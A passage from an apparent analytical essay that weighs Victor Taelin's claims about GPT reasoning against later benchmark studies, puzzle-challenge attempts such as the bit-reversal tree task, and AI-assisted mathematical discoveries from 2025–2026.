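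In one of their examples, Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each ARC-AGI puzzle, tested them automatically, and scored 43%. The transformer generates candidate programs, and not all of them have to be right. If that is the best way to search for programs, then Taelin was right that GPTs need help from other algorithms but wrong to treat the two as rivals. Turing Post reports that Chollet and Knoop later founded a company, Ndea, to pursue this combination.

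Search without a neural network has another drawback. Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* that symbolic methods often depend on specialized languages that take a lot of work to create and may not suit new kinds of problem. Taelin's August 2024 demonstration used a language made for strings of bits, so part of the work was done before the search began. SupGen's more general language reduces that dependence but gives the search many more programs to consider.

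## What later models and controlled studies show

The most direct check of Taelin's prediction would be to give a reasoning model random 20-symbol rows of A::B with his original prompt, but there seems to be no published test of this kind. The prediction market *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently* should have produced one, but it's unclear how the market resolved. In early July 2025, a month before OpenAI released GPT-5, traders put the chance of success at 79%, though that figure is only their opinion.

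The test is easier than it sounds, because a random row of 20 symbols takes only about 13 rewrites on average, far below the maximum of 100. A model that gets 99% of its steps right, with independent errors, would solve almost 90% of random rows. Evidence about much longer work has to come from other tasks.

### Long sequences of simple steps

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. The player may move only one disc at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles its length without adding new rules.

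Apple researchers gave this puzzle to reasoning models in 2025. According to *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, an essay in Communications of the ACM, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the puzzle with seven discs less than 80% of the time and almost never solved it with eight. OpenAI's o3-mini did no better. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the lead researchers, said models still failed when the prompt included the solution algorithm.

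These results show a weakness in the models, but they give Taelin's prediction little support. Solving the puzzle with seven discs takes 127 moves, more than any 20-symbol row of A::B requires. The puzzle is also a standard programming exercise, so the models' failures at eight discs can't be explained by the puzzle being new to them.

The drop from seven discs to eight is steeper than the *pⁿ* formula predicts. A model that completes 127 moves 80% of the time should complete 255 moves about 64% of the time if its errors are independent. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Lawsen argued that the models failed because they ran out of room to write their answers. This is a good objection for large puzzles, since 15 discs would take over 300,000 tokens at about ten per move, far more than Apple allowed. But eight discs need only a few thousand, so the output limit doesn't explain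 the first failures.

Sinha and colleagues offered a better explanation in the study that also used the *pⁿ* formula. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to look up words and keep a running total. The task required no planning or other knowledge. Models made more mistakes when the preceding text contained mistakes. Using a larger model didn't fix this, but training models to reason before answering did. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5 completed more than 1,000 steps in a single reply, and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432. These figures don't translate directly to A::B, because looking up and adding numbers is simpler than finding the right pair in a row of symbols. Still, 1,000 steps is ten times the maximum for a 20-symbol row.

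*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, by calling a language model separately for each move. Every call included the current position and the method for choosing the next move. The system asked for each move several times and accepted an answer once it had come up sufficiently more often than any other. It made no mistakes. This would not count under the rules of Taelin's contest, because ordinary software kept track of the work and the model never had to produce a long answer. But it shows that an unreliable model can be part of a system that does very long symbolic work reliably.

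### Small changes to easy questions

Long tasks mostly test whether a model can keep going. Researchers can test whether it has understood a problem by keeping the problem short and changing details that shouldn't matter.

In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) did this by asking how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has N brothers and M sisters. The answer is M + 1, since Alice is also his sister. The researchers wrote four versions with different small numbers and ran each at least 30 times per model and prompt type.

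A model that understood the question should do about equally well on all four versions. The June 2023 release of GPT-4 got one version right almost every time and another almost never, over 60 attempts at each. Asking it to think carefully made little difference. The researchers also asked easier questions about the same family, such as how many girls there are in total, which has the same answer as the original question. Models solved these whatever the numbers were, so they could parse the sentence and do the addition.

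This is some of the best evidence for Taelin's view of GPT-4. If changing a 3 to a 4 turns success into failure, the model probably isn't working from the structure of the problem. Nezhurina and colleagues also found signs that training data can hide this weakness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on versions of the question that were public before its release than on newer ones, and a small Llama model went from scoring zero to performing strongly after training on the problem.

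Reasoning models had higher average scores, but the scores of o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 still varied a lot between versions. These models came out between September 2024 and early 2025, so the results don't show how current models would do.

Kelly and colleagues tested newer models in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a set of 544 questions that people find easy. They developed the set from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 86%. So the weakness remains, but it is much smaller than GPT-4's swings between nearly 0% and nearly 100%. Taelin's argument was about symbols and rules, but visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

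### Taelin's second puzzle

By October 2024, Taelin had a new $10,000 challenge, which asked for a short program instead of a long series of steps. The program had to rearrange a perfect binary tree, which splits in two at every level until it ends in a row of leaves. A series of left and right turns leads to each leaf, and the program had to move the leaf to the position reached by taking those turns in reverse order. In a tree with eight leaves, the leaf at left-left-right moves to right-left-left. Leaves numbered 0 to 7 end up in the order 0, 4, 2, 6, 1, 5, 3, 7.

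The restrictions make this hard. The program must be a single function that calls itself, without loops or other functions, and it can carry only one extra bit. The solution uses that bit to switch the function between two operations. When the bit is on, the function rearranges each half of the tree and then calls itself with the bit off. When the bit is off, it interleaves the two halves. With eight leaves, the rearranged halves are 0, 2, 1, 3 and 4, 6, 5, 7, and taking one leaf from each in turn gives the answer.

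Taelin said the solution was seven lines long and had taken him about an hour. He wrote, "I claim no AI will EVER solve this problem," a broader claim than his one about GPTs. Entrants could use any AI model and let it think for as long as they liked, but they had to use an approved prompt or one that clearly gave no extra help.

Taelin soon qualified the claim. On October 14, 2024, he wrote that future AIs would obviously solve the puzzle because they would train on it. He also expected someone to win by trying enough prompts, and said he would pay but would consider the win brute force. With these two explanations, he could dismiss almost any success. But in a later reply he set a fairer standard, saying that an AI that invented the function without human help would prove him wrong. He also said he expected OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to solve the puzzle.

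Here are the main attempts that people posted:

| Date | Model | Prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Asked for two functions, then asked to merge them | Correct, but Taelin rejected the prompt |
| December 2024 | o1 | A contestant's own prompt, with hints | Correct in Python, wrong in Haskell |
| February 2025 | o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi | Taelin's | Wrong |
| April 2025 | o3 | The same contestant's prompts, with hints | Correct in Python and Haskell |
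| February 2026 | GPT-5 Pro | Taelin's | Correct |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Taelin's | Correct on a single attempt |

The GPT-5 Pro result came from Lorenzo Battistela, who was reviewing entries for Taelin and had rejected earlier ones because they gave hints or failed tests. The contestant behind the o1 and o3 entries then ran a new test. *Bit-reversal tree challenge* (youqad, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved Taelin's version in just over five minutes, using about 4,500 model tokens. It's unclear whether Taelin paid anyone the prize.

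By 2026, solutions had been online for more than a year, so they may have been in the models' training data. But the program from GPT-5.2 Pro doesn't look like a copy of the o3 solutions, which rearrange the two halves first and then interleave them. GPT-5.2 Pro's program separates alternate leaves first and then rearranges each group. The model also solved a harder version by youqad that removed the extra bit. In place of the bit, it attached an empty leaf to the tree as a signal to switch jobs.

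The December 2024 result is better evidence that the problem was new to the model, since another entrant reported that o1's training data ended in 2023. But the prompt explained the rearrangement and told the model to use a helper function with a true-or-false input. Explaining the task seems fair, since even people misread it. One reader on the challenge page described it as flipping every bit of a leaf's position, which would reverse the order of the leaves. Taelin replied "beautifully explained", although this description contradicts the example in the prompt.

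### What Taelin said about later models

By August 2025, Taelin was using language models for much of his own work. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, thezvi quotes him saying he used Claude Opus 4.1 for programming and o3 for almost everything else. He called GPT-5 "a leap" after it solved several debugging problems that no previous AI had solved for him, but he considered GPT-5 without its reasoning mode about as bad as GPT-4o. Reasoning also made a large difference in the results on long tasks.

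He also kept a set of private tests in the lambda calculus, a tiny programming language in which everything is a function. *Victor Taelin's notes on Gemini 3* (2025) reproduces his account of them. Whenever a model solved his hardest problem, he wrote a harder one. Grok 3 solved one in February 2025, GPT-5 solved the next in August, and Google's Gemini 3 solved a third in November, which was to rotate a list of any length. Taelin said that Gemini 3 found a solution half as complicated as his own, in a fifth of the time.

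These tests are informal, and Taelin didn't say how many attempts each model had. But he designed them to be new, and he had no obvious reason to overstate the models' abilities. The results are therefore strong evidence against his statement that GPTs have "0 reasoning capabilities outside of their training set".

Taelin also described an older test version of a model finding a bug in HVM that he had been unable to find. He called this the first time an AI had solved a real problem before he could. The released Gemini 3 missed the same bug, although it solved about half of his old debugging problems. "It is still an LLM, though," he wrote, listing areas where it was weak, including guessing what a user wants, creative writing and health questions.

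In 2026 Taelin published LamBench, a set of 120 lambda calculus problems. A problem counts as solved only if the model writes a program that passes every test, according to the project description that tromp quoted on Hacker News. In April, AI Beat (2026) reported that the two best models, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, each failed 12 problems. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved fewer than half. The hardest problems include writing a type checker and a Sudoku solver without any built-in data types.

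Taelin did not explicitly retract his April 2024 claims in any of these posts. He conceded particular predictions, praised particular models and kept building a symbolic alternative. But while he used puzzles in 2024 to show that models couldn't reason, by 2026 he was using them to measure which models reasoned best.

### New results in mathematics

Taelin's prediction that GPTs would never develop new science is easier to check, because AI models have since settled well-known open problems. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

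According to the Jacobian conjecture, a map built from polynomials can be undone by another such map if the first map's Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. This determinant measures how the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions.

In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao noted that the example is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. The point about brute force matters because Taelin had said he would attribute a success on his tree puzzle to it. He had also argued that models unable to solve the puzzle would probably not contribute much to research, since it was about 10,000 times easier than proving the Poincaré conjecture (a famous theorem about three-dimensional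 shapes). The models of 2026 could solve the puzzle and contribute to research.

Some discoveries may still require long symbolic work, as Taelin believed. But the Jacobian counterexample shows that a discovery can be hard to find but quick to check, so a model can contribute something new without producing a very long, error-free argument.

### Whether these models are GPTs

Taelin could reply that reasoning models are no longer the systems he was talking about, because developers train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, instead of only teaching them to predict existing text. But this training changes the numbers inside the network, not its architecture. DeepSeek-R1, whose developers published its design, is a transformer, so it counts as a GPT under the rules of Taelin's contest.

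OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish much less about their latest models, so outsiders can't confirm every detail of their architecture. One of these models may contain a component that Taelin would count as a new algorithm. But there is no sign that the progress since 2024 depended on abandoning the transformer.

Tools are a bigger complication because a model that runs code can use the code to do the long symbolic work that Taelin thought GPTs couldn't do. He excluded running code from his prediction about 20-symbol rows, but not from his original claim about science. He later wrote that a reasoning model that could run its own code would easily solve the tree puzzle, which suggests that by then he thought such a model could invent a program he had once said no AI would ever find.
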